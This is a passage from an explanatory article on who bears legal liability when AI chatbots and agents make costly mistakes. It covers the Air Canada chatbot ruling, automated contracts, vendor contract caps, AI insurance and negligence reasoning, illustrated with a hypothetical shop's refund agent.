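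Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. Because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers.

The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. This is negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

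The decision does not bind other courts. It also does not settle how much care is enough, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that could show thorough testing and regular audits would have a better argument, though it might still lose.

The ruling means that the shop may be bound by a false promise from its refund agent, even if its returns page states the correct terms. If the agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a lamp, and the policy allows 30, the shop may have to honour the longer period.

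### When an agent acts

Air Canada's chatbot made a statement, but an agent can also place an order or accept an offer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which predates language models and applies in every US state except New York, lets software form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. A deployer therefore can't refuse to honour a purchase just because no employee approved it.

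The same Act protects people who make mistakes when they deal with a company's software. A customer who accidentally orders 11 lamps instead of one can cancel if the software gave her no chance to correct the order, provided she acts promptly and returns the goods. The rule does not give the company a right to cancel when its own agent makes the mistake.

A Singapore case shows how expensive that can be. In April 2017, after a fault at the exchange Quoine, B2C2's automated trading software sold the cryptocurrency ether there at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020, a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract. A court can undo some contracts when one side knew that the other was mistaken, but no person had known about these trades as they happened. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer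 had known when he wrote the software.

That test suits programs that always do what their programmers specified, but it is harder to apply to a language-model agent, which may agree to a price nobody anticipated. Until courts develop a test for agents, a deployer should assume it may be unable to cancel a bad deal, and should limit what its agents can agree to.

Vendors whose software does part of an employer's job can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's software, which many employers use to screen applications, discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal court in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acted on their behalf. In May 2025, the court allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated,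 and neither released the employers from their own duties.

### How contracts divide the loss

A customer with a complaint about a shop's AI agent will usually turn to the shop, because the customer has no contract with the vendor that built the agent or the company that made its model. Whether the shop can recover any compensation it pays depends on its contract with the vendor, and the vendor's claim against the model maker depends on a separate contract.

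Suppliers of business software commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months. The refund agent costs 50 cents a request, or $60,000 a year. Even if the vendor received all of that and accepted full responsibility, the shop would still have to pay $1.94 million of a $2 million data leak under such a limit. Nor would the limit cover the agent's ordinary errors, which cost $96,000 a year.

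IMDA advises deployers to settle in their contracts who is responsible for security, data protection and performance, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. A performance guarantee has to define what counts as an error and specify who tracks the errors. If the vendor guarantees an error rate below 3% and the agent stays at 2%, the shop bears the cost of all 200 monthly errors. The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, so that the shop can test the new one.

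In the EU, a contract can't remove every claim against a manufacturer. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damage to their property or the loss of personal files without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive doesn't cover deleted business data or purely financial losses such as an unpaid refund.

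### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, while cyber insurance mainly covers attacks and data breaches. A refund that an authorised agent pays to the wrong customer may fit neither. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

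*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The starting number was probably small, since ChatGPT did not launch until late 2022. The figure also includes lawsuits that aren't about mistakes. It gives insurers a reason to be cautious, but is weaker evidence of what a typical deployer will lose.

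Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025, Armilla, which offers such policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London, gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The policy could pay for losses caused by the decline, but the deployer would still bear losses from the original 5% error rate.

For the refund agent, a similar policy might cover a faulty update that doubled the error rate, but not the $8,000 a month the shop already expects to lose. To buy the policy, the shop would need a trustworthy measure of the agent's normal error rate. An audit of 500 decisions a month would provide that measure and help the shop prove when the error rate began to rise.

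### Can a deployer plead that it expected the errors?

Public documents differ on who decides how much error is acceptable. The Utah agreement, which covers a single company, is the only one in the table with a pass mark.

| Document | Does it bind deployers of agents? | Who decides how much error is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | No | The deployer |
| Singapore's framework | No | The deployer, by judging whether the residual risk is tolerable |
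| EU AI Act | For high-risk uses, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly the developer, who must reach an "appropriate" accuracy and declare it |
| US model risk guidance of April 2026 | No, it excludes agents | Nobody |
| Utah's terms for Legion Health | Yes, for one company | The state, which requires more than 98% agreement with doctors, then more than 99% |

Expecting the errors is not a defence under any of these documents. Since January 2026, California law has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. But a deployer that has written down an expected error rate will struggle to argue that an error of that kind was unforeseeable.

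Expecting errors can still help a deployer in a negligence case, because negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The formula closely resembles the cost rule for asking a person.

If a review costs $3 and clerks catch 80% of errors, reviewing a request with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 prevents $8 of expected loss, and a court could reasonably call it careless to skip that review. Reviewing a request with a 2% chance of losing $40 prevents only 64 cents of expected loss, so skipping it is easier to defend. The calculation has to include customers' losses as well as the shop's, and courts don't apply it mechanically. But it gives the shop a better argument than an average error rate, because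 it explains why the shop checked some requests and not others.

Testing an AI agent carefully doesn't excuse an organisation from paying a debt. If a customer returns a lamp and the sales contract entitles her to $40, the shop owes her that money however carefully it tested the agent. She doesn't have to prove negligence, and it doesn't matter that the agent gets 98% of decisions right.

A written error limit can therefore help either side. It is evidence of care if the shop's records show that it audited refusals, found customers the agent had wrongly turned down and paid them. But if the records show only that managers expected 200 wrong decisions a month and never looked for the people affected, the customers' lawyers will want to use those records against the shop in court.
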